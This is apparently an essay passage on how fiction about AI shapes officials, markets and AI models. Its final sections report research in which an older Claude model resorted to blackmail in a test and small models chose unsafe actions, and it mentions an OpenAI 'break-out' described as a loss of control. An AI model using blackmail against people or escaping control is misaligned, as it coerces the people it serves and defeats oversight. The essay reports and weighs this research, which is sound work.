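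No pause followed. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Vance opposed slowing down and called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". In December, according to Infox.ru's *Вэнс* (2026), he warned that AI could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, a worry about jobs and power rather than extinction. The administration did issue two directives on AI and security in June 2026, which the Arms Control Association notes include protections against releasing models with undetected flaws. Their timing is consistent with influence from the vice-president's reading, but equally consistent with influence from any other warning he had heard in the previous year.

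The date in the title of *AI 2027* may have lost the scenario some goodwill in the White House. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus writes that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser, was annoyed when Kokotajlo's forecast moved later. Marcus, a critic of the scenario, was annoyed too. The forecasters have since moved back towards 2027, but an official who felt misled may not check for updates.

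In *Europe 2031*, a scenario by eight researchers, policy specialists and investors, Europe falls behind in AI and can't defend itself against AI-powered hackers. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* reports that members of the European Parliament have read it and that it has informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany. The article's writer, who has published a book of hypothetical scenarios, finds this alarming because such stories start from a disaster and work backwards. Kokotajlo and colleagues, however, say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. An official reading quickly can't easily tell which method produced a story.

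Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and argue that scenarios resembling science-fiction blockbusters increasingly shape policy. Among other examples, they cite a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the risk of extinction from AI. That warning came from a short public statement signed by experts, with no plot or characters, so the speech is better evidence that a plain statement with the right signatures can reach powerful people than that a story is needed to reach them.

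### Film references in military thinking

Officials also refer to films when they explain policies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* calls these references "rhetorical repertoires" and describes how American defence officials use them to convey the stakes and uses of military AI. Talk of Terminators may hide duller uses, such as processing data and supporting decisions, which are likely to affect wars sooner.

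This evidence shows how officials talk, but it doesn't show that any film changed which weapons they bought. Officials may instead choose a policy first and then look for a film to illustrate it. Shultz did something similar with *The Day After*.

A film can also help a speaker dismiss a fear. In September 2026, IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reported that the vice-president had rejected the idea of AI seizing nuclear weapons and unleashing killer robots, while warning that the most powerful models already posed serious cybersecurity risks. The OpenAI break-out two months earlier was both a loss of control and a hack, but a listener might conclude from Vance's remarks that only hacking is a real risk.

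### The story that may have moved share prices

Investors are a larger audience than a cabinet, but they can act on a story within hours. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written with Alap Shah in the form of a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI has replaced so many office workers that unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen by 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026).

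On Monday the Dow Jones index fell by 800 points, or a little under 2%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction." Citrini's founder said he would never have released the essay for free if he had known it could affect the market, according to gmt8press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026).

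Commentators disagreed about how much the essay contributed to the selling. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called it the primary reason. Fintool's *A Viral Substack Post Is Tanking the Stock Market* (2026) blamed it in the headline, but added that new uncertainty about tariffs had already rattled investors. A columnist for TheStreet Pro noted that the financial media had spent most of the day blaming tariffs, though he thought fear of AI caused more of the selling. FXStreet (2026) attributed it mainly to investors adjusting their positions after expectations had risen too far.

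Shares exposed to AI were also falling before Citrini's essay appeared. Edwards (2026), in *Friday the 13th brings global selloff in stocks and gold*, reports that the S&P 500 lost 1.57% on 12 February as traders sold these shares, and that its software companies were already down 27% from the previous autumn. The market therefore fell nearly as much before the essay as it did after it. A better test of the essay's effect than the size of the fall would be to compare software companies, which the essay should have hurt most, with importers, which the tariff news should have hurt most.

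Even if the essay did cause much of the fall, investors didn't necessarily believe it. A trader who thinks the scenario is nonsense may still sell, in case it frightens others and they push the price down. This could make markets unusually sensitive to a vivid story. It also limits the effect of a disclaimer like Citrini's, which clearly stated that the essay wasn't a prediction. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, but the selling had already happened. One day's share prices don't show whether the essay is right about 2028.

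### AI models as readers

AI models learn from text that includes stories about AI. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that science fiction is the most likely source of Claude's expectations about how AIs behave. This may help to explain why an older version of Claude resorted to blackmail in a test. When the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AIs behaving well, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Adding the stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.

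The evidence that stories about bad AIs do harm is weaker. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, then asked them to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in various situations, some based on *AI 2027*. A model trained on ordinary text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised this to 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved ones cut it to 9%. On topics the added documents hadn't covered, the bad examples made no difference, but the good ones still helped. After further training to turn the models into assistants, the one given extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one.

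These documents included news articles and research papers as well as fiction, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stories. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) makes the link sound settled, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained without science fiction would still use blackmail.
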